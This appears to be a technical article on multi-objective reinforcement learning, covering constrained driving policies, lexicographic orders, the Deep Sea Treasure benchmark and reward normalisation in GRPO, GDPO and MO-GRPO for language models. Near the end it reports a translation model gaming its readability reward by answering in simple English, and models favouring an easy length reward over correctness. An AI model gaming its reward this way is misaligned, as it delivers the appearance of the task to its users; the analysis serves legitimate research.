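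They also tested a variant on driving data from Nuro, a self-driving company where several of them worked. Compared with Recovery RL alone, it reduced collisions by 2% and harsh braking by 38%, so comfort improved much more than safety. The task did not suffer, as the cars also travelled farther. The researchers report that the results carried over to real vehicles but give no figures.

Zhou and colleagues also object that the standard formulation limits only the average cost. A car that crashes once in a hundred drives meets the limit in the earlier example even if it crashes every time it comes to one rare kind of junction. They want the limit to hold in every situation the car can reach. Their algorithm only approximates this, because it has no separate multiplier for each situation and relies on the critic's predictions, which are likely to be least accurate in the situations the car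 has encountered least often.

### Safety learned from other people's choices

All these methods need someone to write down what counts as a cost. Critics of constraints object that a mistake in the cost function can produce an unsafe agent, just as a mistake in the reward can. Ray and colleagues reply that a program can learn costs from human judgements, as it can learn rewards, and that costs should transfer better between tasks than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next, whereas "do not hit a person" applies to both.

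Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, tested a version of this. They assume a crowd of users who want different things but all avoid the same dangers. Each user compares pairs of recorded behaviours, and a model learns a reward r̂ that explains the choices. A designer with a new task, whose own reward r_new ignores safety, can then train on

(1 − ω) × r_new + ω × r̂

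The simulated robots had goals such as running at a certain speed while keeping out of forbidden areas. In one experiment, a single group of users contributed ten times as much data as any other. With the weight ω set to 0.1, the agents earned a high task reward but often broke the safety rules on many tasks. Raising ω to 0.9 made them safe on every task, but they did well only on tasks that matched what the largest group wanted.

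Another comparison suggests that something other than the weighted sum caused both failures. In the table, a task reward of 1 is the reward achieved by an agent with access to the true safety signal, and a safety cost of 1 is the cost incurred by an agent that ignored safety. The figures are averages over six environments.

| Training | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
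| Equal mix with r̂ from ordinary preferences | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Equal mix with r̂ from preferences about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Skills learned from ordinary preferences | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

The second and third rows use a plain sum with equal weights. The sum worked well when the learned term contained only safety. With ordinary preferences, r̂ also contained the users' own goals, which compete with the new task. Raising ω to protect safety therefore raised the weight on those goals too.

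The last row is Lin and Brown's own method. It first learns a range of skills that match what different users prefer. A second policy then chooses among them to maximise only the new task's reward. That reward leaves out safety because the agent can only act through skills that already meet the safety requirement. When one group dominated the data, the method's average scores changed by less than 0.02, while those of the mixed rewards worsened by at least 0.1.

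Lin and Brown simulated the crowd, generating its preferences from known rewards with a safety penalty shared by all users. When they flipped some of the choices at random, safety got worse while the task reward hardly changed. Real people disagree about what is dangerous, so skills learned from a real crowd's preferences might not be safe.

### Strict order, and room for the lower goals

A designer who thinks in ranks may want to do without both weights and limits and use a lexicographic order, where a lower goal only breaks ties. Take four invented cars:

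| Car | Crashes per 1,000 drives | Trips completed | Comfort out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0% | 10 |
| Cautious | 1.0 | 97% | 4 |
| Smooth | 1.2 | 96% | 8 |
| Fast | 6.0 | 99% | 5 |

If safety is ranked first with no tolerance, the parked car wins regardless of its other scores. If the parked car is removed, the cautious car wins by 0.2 crashes per 1,000 drives, and would win even if its comfort score were zero. Two policies almost never tie exactly on a goal measured on a continuous scale, so a strict order masks every goal below the first by design. The deciding difference may also be sampling noise. If two cars each have a true crash rate of 1 in 100 drives, their measured rates will typically differ by about 0.1 percentage points after 10,000 test drives each, and a strict order would choose between them on that difference.

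Allowing some slack on the top goal solves this problem. The agent keeps every policy whose score on that goal is within a tolerance of the best, then compares those policies on the next goal. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond et al., 2022) builds such a tolerance into its learning algorithms. Suppose the designer accepts up to 2 more crashes per 1,000 drives than the safest car has. The first three cars pass, and the cautious one wins on completed trips. If the designer also accepts a completion rate up to one percentage point below the cautious car's, the smooth car passes too and wins on comfort.

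Allowing more slack on the top goal does not always help the lowest one. With a tolerance of 6 crashes, the fast car passes the safety test and eliminates the other three because it completes the most trips. Comfort falls from 8 to 5, and crashes rise fivefold. Safety doesn't count at all within the tolerance, so optimizing the second goal can use up all of it. The designer doesn't have to set an exchange rate between crashes and trips, but still has to decide how many crashes are too few to matter.

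An agent that applies the tolerance at every decision can also give up more safety than the designer expects. If a drive involves 100 decisions and each may add 0.1 crashes per 1,000 drives, together they may add 10 crashes per 1,000 drives.

Unlike a fixed limit, a tolerance can always be met, because the best achievable policy passes however bad it is. A limit of one crash per 1,000 drives may be impossible for a beginner to meet, and then the multiplier just keeps rising. But a tolerance doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. If the best available car crashes on every tenth drive, it still passes, whereas a fixed limit would at least show that no car is good enough.

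Test-driven reinforcement learning, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, extends the idea of a limit to every goal. The designer defines the task as a set of tests the agent has to pass, with nothing to maximise. Roy and colleagues' requirement that the agent succeed in 99% of episodes is a pass mark of this kind for the main goal. For the four cars, a designer could require at most 2 crashes per 1,000 drives, at least 95% of trips completed and a comfort score of at least 7. Only the smooth car passes all three tests. The fast car's extra trips can't make up for its crashes, because completing more than 95% of trips earns no extra credit.

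Pass marks are harder to use when no car passes every test. If the designer raises the pass mark for comfort to 9, the smooth and cautious cars each pass only safety and trips, while the parked car passes only safety and comfort. All three pass two tests, so counting passes can't separate them. The designer has to decide which test matters more or how much credit a near miss gets, which means setting priorities or weights again.

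## Deep Sea Treasure, a task in which no weights give a compromise

A designer who goes back to weights will find none that produce intermediate behaviour in Deep Sea Treasure. Peter Vamplew and colleagues proposed this small task in 2011 as a benchmark for multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps a separate reward for each goal instead of adding the rewards up.

Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) describe the rules in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*. A submarine starts in the top-left corner of a grid and moves one square at a time. Each step subtracts one point from the time score, and the episode ends when the submarine reaches one of ten treasures. Treasures farther from the start are worth more. Nothing in the task is random, and the submarine can reach only 60 squares.

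| Treasure | Fewest steps | Points behind the leaders at the break-even weight | Average treasure from randomising, for the same average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.9 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.7 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 5.4 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.0 | 48.8 |
| 16 | 9 | 5.8 | 55.7 |
| 24 | 13 | 8.6 | 83.0 |
| 50 | 14 | 5.8 | 89.8 |
| 74 | 17 | 5.3 | 110.3 |
| 124 | 19 | 0 | 124 |

The treasure values are those listed for the original version in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanazawa and Gupta, 2023). The paper also reports the hypervolume of the Pareto front, the area of all outcomes that some point on the front beats, measured here from a corner at zero treasure and 200 steps. Calculating it from the first two columns gives 22,855, the same as the paper's figure. All ten routes are on the front because more treasure always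 takes more steps.

### Why the middle never wins

Suppose one unit of treasure is worth w steps. A route that brings T units in t steps then scores

wT − t

The nearest treasure scores w − 1 and the farthest scores 124w − 19. These scores are equal when 123w = 18, or w is about 0.146. At that weight every other route scores at least 1.9 points less, as the third column shows. Lowering w reduces the scores of these middle routes more than the nearest one's, because their treasures are larger than the nearest, and raising w increases their scores less than the farthest one's, because their treasures are smaller than the farthest. So the nearest treasure scores highest below 0.146, the farthest scores highest above it, and the other eight never do.

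At w = 0.14 the submarine picks up a single unit of treasure and stops, as it would if treasure were worth almost nothing. Raising w to 0.15 makes it travel 19 steps, the same behaviour as when time hardly matters. A designer who raises the weight because the submarine neglects treasure therefore gets one that neglects time, since the optimum masks treasure below the threshold and time above it.

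The cause is that the front is concave, meaning it sags inwards between its ends. If we plot treasure against time, all outcomes with the same weighted score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. The best outcome is the last one the line touches as it moves towards more treasure and less time. If the front bulged outwards, that outcome could be in the middle for some slopes, but on a concave front it is always at one of the ends.

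With other treasure values, weights can produce compromises. Kanazawa and Gupta also use a version whose front bulges, with values of 0.7, 8.2, 11.5, 14.0 and so on up to 23.7. With a penalty of 2 units of treasure per step, the best route takes 3 steps. It takes 7 steps at 1.2 units and 13 at 0.8. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a map on which each treasure is the best choice for about a tenth of all possible weights, because only two policies in the original task are ever best under a weighted sum. MO-Gymnasium's *Deep Sea Treasure* loads a bulging map by default, so anyone who wants to study the problem there has to select the concave one.

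### What trained agents found

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained agents on the original treasures with 11 evenly spaced pairs of weights and repeated the experiment ten times. They discounted later rewards by 10% per step, which reduces the value of distant treasures and raises the break-even weight to about 0.43. In theory, four of the 11 weightings should then lead to the nearest treasure and seven to the farthest. After training, the agents went only to those two treasures.

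Pareto Q-learning, which stores a set of undominated outcomes for each action instead of a single score, found nine of the ten treasures. Shah and Jeewa count the tenth, 24 units after 13 steps, as missed. At their discount, however, that treasure is worth only 6.78 units, while the treasure of 16 units after 9 steps is worth 6.89 and takes less time to reach. The tenth treasure is therefore not on the discounted front, and Pareto Q-learning found all nine that are.

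Hypervolume, which researchers often use to grade these methods, barely drops when the compromises are missing. The nearest and farthest treasures alone cover 22,462 of the 22,855 points of area, or 98%, because 124 is so much larger than the other values. In Shah and Jeewa's experiment, the weighted sums scored 97% of the maximum with two treasures. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) reports that an older method found only the two extremes, and Kanazawa and Gupta give its hypervolume as 22,437. A reader who saw only the scores would think the method had nearly solved the task, because one large value can mask the others in an evaluation as it can in a reward.

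Masking can also arise in learning, even with a bulging front, where weighted sums can in principle find every treasure. Kanazawa and Gupta trained one network to produce many different policies and added a bonus for outcomes unlike the others. Without the bonus, the policies got stuck on the two treasures nearest the start, even in the version with the bulging front.

### Randomising between the extremes

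A good reply to all this is that the submarine can choose at random between the nearest and farthest treasures. With the right odds, this yields far more treasure than each of the eight middle routes for the same average time. If the submarine tosses a coin before each dive to choose between the two, it brings back an average of 62.5 units in an average of 10 steps, while the best fixed route of at most 10 steps brings back 16. The last column of the table gives the same comparison for every route.

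If only averages matter and the agent may randomise, the middle routes are not on the Pareto front, so a weighted sum loses nothing by skipping them. But no weight singles out the coin toss between the two extremes, because all mixtures of them tie at the break-even weight and one extreme is best at any other weight. The constrained task "collect as much treasure as possible in an average of 10 steps" has the coin toss as its exact solution. A Lagrangian method would move the penalty per step up and down around 6.8 units of treasure, and the submarine would switch between the two extremes.

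In many tasks, an agent can also mix behaviours within an episode. A car can take some bends quickly and others slowly, so its average speed and comfort over a long drive can fall almost anywhere between those of an all-fast and an all-slow drive. The submarine cannot mix this way because it makes only one choice per episode.

The limit matters when the agent must be predictable. Kanazawa and Gupta point out that people who deploy trained agents often prefer policies that do not randomise, because quality is hard to guarantee otherwise. It also matters when each outcome counts individually. If the submarine carries air for 15 steps, the crew will suffocate on half the dives when a coin toss decides the route, and the 14-step route is the best one.

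Cassimon and colleagues describe the difference with a utility function u, which gives the value of a total outcome R, here the treasure and time of one dive. An agent can maximise the average utility of single episodes, E[u(R)], or the utility of the average episode, u(E[R]). The second target is sensible for traffic lights, which run the same policy repeatedly. A program that searches once for a good network design should be judged by that one result, so the first target suits it better. The two targets are the same when u is a weighted sum, but they can lead to opposite behaviour when u is curved.

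### Curved utilities and their price

A curved utility gives less and less for each further gain on a goal and takes away more and more for each further loss. For the submarine, one could use

u = ln(1 + T) + 1 − e^(t/10)

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 unit in 1 step | 0.59 |
| 16 units in 9 steps | 1.37 |
| 50 units in 14 steps | 0.88 |
| 124 units in 19 steps | −0.86 |
| Coin toss, averaging the utility of single dives | −0.13 |
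| Coin toss, utility of the average dive | 2.43 |

The best fixed route is now the one with 16 units, which is not the best under any weighted sum. A weighted sum has to use the same exchange rate between steps and treasure everywhere, but under the curve the rate changes. Saving a step is worth about 0.2 units of treasure after the shortest route, about 4 after the 9-step route, and about 84 after the longest. The last two rows also show that the coin toss ranks below the best fixed route only if each dive is scored separately.

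Adding up curves like these is a soft form of maximin (maximizing the lowest score) and works much like the geometric mean in the drone's reward.

The designer still has to choose numbers, and an exponential penalty on the wrong scale can be as dominant as any large weight. The 10 in the formula sets how quickly the time penalty grows. At 15, the 50-unit route is best, and at 20, the route to the farthest treasure is best again. At 5, the route to the nearest treasure is best, because the longest route then loses almost 44 points for time, while no treasure adds more than 4.8.

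Curved utilities are also harder to learn with, because the agent's best next action depends on what it has already collected. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) give the example of an agent that maximises the product of two totals. It can earn either 1 on both goals or 10 on the first and nothing on the second. Counting only future rewards, the balanced choice is better, with a product of 1 against 0. But if the agent has already earned 10 on the second goal, the lopsided choice brings the totals to 10 and 10, a product of 100, while the balanced choice brings them to 1 and 11, a product of 11. Standard algorithms rely on the current state being enough to choose the next action, which it isn't here.

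Besides weighted sums, Shah and Jeewa tried Chebyshev scalarisation, which multiplies each goal's shortfall from an ideal outcome by a weight and aims to make the largest result as small as possible. This method can in theory select treasures in the concave part of the front, but in their experiment it found one more treasure than the weighted sums, and which one varied between runs.

Ignoring the steps already taken may be part of the reason. Take 124 units in one step as the ideal, count each missing unit of treasure as 0.176 and each extra step as 1, and judge each route by the larger of its two shortfalls. At the start, the 50-unit route is best, with a shortfall of 13. Suppose the submarine recalculates at every step with the same weights but counts only the steps still ahead. After four steps to the right, the 74-unit treasure is 13 steps away and its shortfall is 12, so the submarine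 switches to it. After ten steps it switches again, to the farthest treasure, which it reaches after 19 steps in total.

The remedy is to give the agent running totals of the reward it has collected. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) combines Chebyshev scalarisation with a network that receives these totals, and reports that this captures policies in the concave part. Adding the totals makes the problem larger, because the agent has to learn what to do for each combination of situation and totals. Peng and colleagues keep this manageable by rounding the totals to a grid. They prove that their method comes close to the best policy in reasonable time if the utility has no sudden jumps and the number of goals is small.

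Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, address another difficulty, which arises when the utility applies to average returns. The learner needs the utility's slope at the true average but can only estimate that average. Suppose the utility is ln(x) and the true average is 1, so the slope is 1/x = 1. If the estimates are 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, their mean is correct, but the slopes computed from them average 1.33. By their analysis, this bias made earlier methods need about 16 times as much data to halve the error, where ordinary reinforcement learning needs about four times as much. They prove that a better sampling scheme restores the ordinary rate, and that the scheme is unnecessary if the utility is smooth enough.

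### Whether one number can carry every goal

Deep Sea Treasure also bears on a wider dispute. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising a single numerical reward is enough to explain intelligence and all its abilities. In their view, one number can represent weighted combinations of goals as well as cautious or risk-seeking attitudes, and methods with several rewards are solutions to special cases.

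In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that a weighted combination restricts which solutions an agent can find, citing concave fronts as the reason. They added that an agent which sees only the total has no information to help it adapt when priorities change, whereas one that sees each reward separately can learn about all of them and adapt almost at once. They also reversed the argument about generality, pointing out that methods for several rewards cover the single case, since a single reward is a list with one entry, but methods for a single reward don't cover several.

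The objection about concave fronts holds for weighted sums but not for every scalar reward. A designer who wants the 16-unit route can give the submarine no reward until the end of the dive, then a reward equal to u from the formula above. The best policy under this reward is the compromise. However, the submarine has to keep count of its steps and learn without feedback until the end, and the designer has to know the right curve in advance. Silver and colleagues can therefore fairly claim that a single number can express such a preference, but only if someone has already worked out the trade-off. The point about changing priorities still holds, because the submarine cannot tell from the final reward how much of it came from treasure.

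Lexicographic orders are a harder case, and Vamplew and colleagues cite them as preferences that no scalar can represent. The difficulty is the continuity axiom, an assumption of expected-utility theory. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. The axiom requires that for some probability p strictly between 0 and 1, they are indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

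Let A be a smooth, safe drive, B a jerky, safe drive and C a crash. Suppose someone who puts safety strictly first must choose between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. They choose B whenever p is below 1, because the gamble then carries some risk of a crash. At p = 1 the gamble is simply A, so they prefer it. No value of p makes them indifferent, so the continuity axiom fails.

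No finite penalty reproduces this preference. If A is worth 1 point, B is worth 0 and a crash loses M points, the gamble beats B whenever the crash risk is below 1/(M + 1). With a penalty of a million, the car still accepts a crash risk of one in two million for a smooth ride. For a fixed, finite set of policies, however, a large enough penalty gives the strict order. Of the four invented cars in the previous section, the cautious one has 0.2 fewer crashes per 1,000 drives than the smooth one but scores 4 points lower on comfort, so any penalty above 20,000 comfort points ranks it higher. Two cars with the same difference in comfort but a smaller difference in crashes would need a larger penalty.

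*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney, 2023) proves that a preference can be expressed as maximising a scalar reward exactly when it meets the standard axioms of expected utility, including continuity, and one further condition on how preferences are consistent over time. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate) concludes that Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current step, cannot express most multi-objective tasks. The submarine's final reward avoids this limit only because the agent also observes the step count.

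These theorems identify which preferences a reward can express, but they do not show that people actually hold the others. Hardly anyone would accept any amount of discomfort to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk, so a large finite penalty may describe most designers' preferences better than the strict order they state.

### In defence of the plain sum

In practice, simple sums have often performed well against more complex methods. Much of the evidence comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once and their training errors must be combined. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin et al., 2022) found that adding the errors, together with standard techniques for stabilising training, matched or beat more complex methods in both supervised and reinforcement learning. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning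 Even Help?* (Xin et al., 2022) found that such methods gave no improvement over well-tuned weighted sums.

Those results are a reason not to credit a new method with gains that careful tuning would also have brought. They are less relevant to the submarine, because the tested methods mostly change how a network combines the updates for its tasks, not which compromise the designer asks for. Also, a large network can often do well on several tasks at once, but the submarine cannot reach a distant treasure quickly, however well it learns.

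Weighted sums also did better in Shah and Jeewa's second experiment, Four-Room, in which an agent collects three kinds of object on the way to a goal and the true front is unknown. Over 64 weightings, they found more distinct solutions than Chebyshev scalarisation and reached a hypervolume of 71, compared with 49. The agents trained on sums concentrated on one kind of object, while the Chebyshev agents mostly balanced the other two. Pareto Q-learning, which clearly did best in Deep Sea Treasure, could not be used here because its tables would have grown too large.

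Deep Sea Treasure proves that inward-bending fronts can occur, but it doesn't show that they are common. Cassimon and colleagues consider the original task too basic to represent practical problems, and they propose a version with fuel as a third goal and a submarine that has to accelerate and brake. For a real task, the designer can train agents at several weights and compare the outcomes. If behaviour changes gradually, tuning the weights is a reasonable way to find a compromise. If it jumps from one extreme to the other, the designer can train again from new starting points near the jump to rule out a failure of learning. If the jump persists, this suggests that finer weights will not help, but a limit or a curved utility might.

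## Language models trained on a sum of normalised rewards

Developers of language models usually want an answer to be correct, follow the format that another program expects, and not be too long. Like designers of robots and cars, they tend to score each requirement separately and add up the scores. Many then train on the total with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which normalises the total for each prompt.

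GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper by Zhihong Shao and colleagues, and Girgis and colleagues used a constrained version of it for their driving planner. It has no critic. Instead it compares a model's answers to the same prompt with one another:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, between four and 16 in the experiments below that give a number.
2. The algorithm adds up the rewards of each answer to get its total, R.
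3. It computes each answer's advantage, A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation).
4. It makes the tokens (words or parts of words) in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

### Four answers and two rewards

Suppose a right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one earns −3, and the correct format earns 1. The model writes four responses, one for each combination of right or wrong answer and correct or incorrect format.

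| Answer | Correctness | Format | Total | GRPO advantage | Advantage if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, in the right format | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Right, in the wrong format | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Wrong, in the right format | −3 | 1 | −2 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Wrong, in the wrong format | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.00 | −1.73 |

The totals have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 3.51. A correct answer raises the advantage by 6/3.51, or about 1.71, and the right format raises it by about 0.28. The ratio is still six to one because dividing the total by the standard deviation scales both effects equally.

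Normalising each reward before adding them makes the ratio of correctness to format one to one. Format now has a clear effect, but a right answer in the wrong format ties with a wrong answer in the right format. That tie may be reasonable if a program has to read the output, since both answers are useless to it, but it makes no sense if a person reads the output. Doubling the weight on correctness after normalising breaks the tie, giving totals of 2.60, 0.87, −0.87 and −2.60. A weight of six restores the original proportions.

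### GDPO and the size of a lead

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, object to GRPO for a different reason. With two answers per prompt and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, unequal totals can be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. In all three cases GRPO gives the worse answer an advantage of −0.71 and the better one 0.71, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the lead. Liu and colleagues argue that an answer that leads by two requirements should affect training more than one that leads by one.

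Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each reward within the group and adds the results. It then normalises these sums over the whole batch of prompts, so that the advantages do not grow as designers add more rewards. Without this last step, some training runs failed to converge. Before the batch step, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41.

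In this example, neither reward dominates by scale, since both run from 0 to 1 and count equally. The better answer always gets the higher advantage, but GRPO's advantages don't reflect that the model should learn more from one prompt than from another. With the four answers above, all four advantages differ, but correctness counts six times as much as format. Normalising each reward first corrects that proportion but creates a tie between advantages.

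When two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every answer, GDPO gives every answer an advantage of zero, as GRPO does. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO can separate answers with equal totals, but it can't in their example. Two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second, so every total is 1. By the paper's formula, the first reward normalises to 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the second to −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, so the two values for each answer sum to zero. With three or more rewards, GDPO can sometimes separate answers with equal totals.

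### Tool calling, with and without the division

A simpler way to restore the size of the lead is to subtract the mean and skip the division. Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2's version of GRPO already do this to avoid a bias related to question difficulty. Totals of 0 and 1 then give ±0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.

Liu and colleagues compared all three methods on tool calling, in which a model must call the right software function with the right inputs. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1, as in the four-answer example. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 examples, with four answers per prompt, and averaged the results of five training runs.

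| Training | Average accuracy | Answers in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO did best on both measures. Its lead was smaller on a model twice the size, where it scored 40.9% against 39.2% for accuracy and 82.2% against 81.6% for format.

The zero is harder to explain if the lost distinction was the main problem, because skipping the division recovers part of that distinction. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training, but scale may also have contributed. When all four answers to a prompt are equally correct, only the format separates them, and GRPO's division enlarges this small difference to ±0.87, about the same as for a difference in correctness elsewhere. Without the division it stays at ±0.5, while the best and worst of the four answers in the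 first table get ±3.5. Prompts that could teach the format then have little influence within the batch.

### Short answers to hard problems

Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition-level maths problems, with 16 answers per problem. One reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the other was for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO did. After about 400 steps, correctness under GRPO began to fall again and the model's longest answers became much longer.

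GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO on every test. It was also more accurate for the smallest model, by 6.3 percentage points on AIME, a difficult American school competition. For the two larger models, GRPO was slightly more accurate in four of the ten comparisons and tied with GDPO in one.

GDPO controls length more strictly partly because of how it normalises rewards. If eight of 16 answers are correct and one of those eight is too long, GRPO gives that answer the same advantage as a short wrong one, because both have a total reward of 1. GDPO divides the length reward by its own standard deviation, which is small because 15 of the 16 answers comply. The long correct answer gets an advantage of −2.78, and each short wrong one gets −0.72. As with the rescaled crash penalty in the first section, rare violations count for more, so with equal weights GDPO pushes the model away from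 a long correct answer more strongly than from a short wrong one.

The code experiment added a third reward for programs that run without errors. With only the rewards for tests passed and length, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 points over GRPO on four benchmarks. With all three rewards, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and fewer programs with errors on all four benchmarks. On Codeforces, for example, 13.6% of GDPO's answers were too long, compared with 16.9% for GRPO, and 1.8% of its programs had errors, compared with 2.5%.

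### An easier reward that wins at almost any weight

A model can earn the length reward just by writing less, which is much easier than solving harder problems to earn the correctness reward. Liu and colleagues therefore tried to protect correctness in a seven-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 while keeping the weight on correctness at 1.

The weights of 0.75 and 0.5 had almost no effect. On AIME, the share of overlong answers shifted by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO and by 1.3 and 0.6 points under GDPO. Lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 did not reliably make answers longer. Overlong answers on AIME clearly increased under both methods only when the weight was 0.25. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model often maximises the easier reward unless the weights are very different.

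The sum itself explains some of this insensitivity to the weights. Suppose a short answer to a problem is right with probability p and a long one with probability q. If length has weight w, the short answer earns p + w on average and the long one earns q, so the long answer is better only if q − p is greater than w. When w is 1, no gain in accuracy can justify a long answer. When w is 0.5, the long answer has to be more than 50 percentage points likelier to be right, which few problems will allow. When w is 0.25, the gain has to be more than 25 points, which is plausible on a hard exam. For many problems, then, length masks correctness even at the optimum, and a perfect learner would have been nearly as insensitive to the weights as the trained models were.

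GRPO can also cancel the weight. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, their totals differ only by w, and dividing by the standard deviation removes w from the advantages. The model then learns to be brief as quickly at a weight of 0.25 as at 1. Liu and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which can discard such prompts, so the effect on their results may have been small.

Their remedy is to pay the easier reward only once the harder one reaches a threshold t:

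r_easy counts in full if r_hard ≥ t, and as 0 otherwise

Here an answer earns the length point only if it is short and correct. HPRS similarly multiplies the comfort score by the scores ranked above it. The table gives results for the seven-billion-parameter model on AIME and on MATH, a set of easier competition problems.

| Training | AIME: right | AIME: too long | MATH: right | MATH: too long |
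|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
| GRPO, length paid only if right | 53.3% | 29.2% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| GDPO, length paid only if right | 57.7% | 12.3% | 93.9% | 1.4% |

With the condition, a short answer with chance p of being right earns p(1 + w) on average, so at a weight of 1 a long answer earns more if it more than doubles that chance. Suppose length raises the chance from 10% to 40% on a hard problem. Under the plain reward, the short answer earns 1.1 and the long one 0.4. Under the conditioned reward, the short answer earns 0.2 and the long one 0.4. On an easy problem, where length raises the chance from 90% to 95%, the short answer earns more under both rewards. This fits the results, in which overlong answers reappeared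 mainly on AIME.

The condition also makes adjusting the weights effective again. As Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the conditioned reward from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong answers rose steadily under both methods. The condition also corrects how GDPO treats the long right answer. In the group of 16 above, that answer's advantage becomes 0.11, and a short wrong answer's becomes −1.82.

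GDPO with the condition beat GRPO with the condition on both accuracy and length, so it did not just trade one for the other. The size of its advantage is uncertain, because the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, which makes a lead of 4.4 points little more than one problem, and Liu and colleagues don't report the spread across training runs for these figures.

A drawback of this condition is that the length reward gives the model no guidance on problems it never solves, because a wrong answer gets no reward for being short.

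### MO-GRPO and the reward with the widest spread

Four months before GDPO, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had proposed normalising each reward within the group and adding up the results. Their method is GDPO without the final step over the batch, but their objection to GRPO is domination by scale. They prove that, with a very large group of answers, the correlation between reward i and the GRPO advantage is

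(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ × σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the reward's standard deviation, σ is the total reward's standard deviation, and Xᵢ is the sum of the reward's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are unrelated, the correlation with the advantage reduces to σᵢ/σ. Two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. In the four-answer example, the correlations are 0.16 for format and 0.99 for correctness. MO-GRPO makes both correlations 0.71, and with K unrelated rewards it makes each one 1/√K.

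A reward can have a wide spread because of noise as well as real differences in quality. Ichihara and colleagues tested this with a choice among 50 options, each with a hidden value. The three rewards were this value plus random errors with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the middle reward also had a tenth of the noisiest one subtracted from it. On average, all three rewards rank the options identically, so they do not conflict. GRPO still learned the two more precise rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three, so GRPO's failure is an example of masking in learning, as with the two cars.

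In one experiment, three small models were trained to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more than the accuracy score. One model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. It answered in simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy.

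| Model and training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Sum | Judge prefers it to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.39 | 53.0% |
| Qwen, MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 88.8% |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.45 | 76.8% |

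The judge, another language model called GPT-4o-mini, preferred MO-GRPO's translations every time, yet GRPO's always had the higher summed reward. GRPO was therefore optimising the sum as intended, and the readability score masked accuracy at the optimum because it did not depend on the text being in Japanese. MO-GRPO helped because it changed the weights. A designer could have changed them by hand or rewarded readability only when the text was in Japanese.

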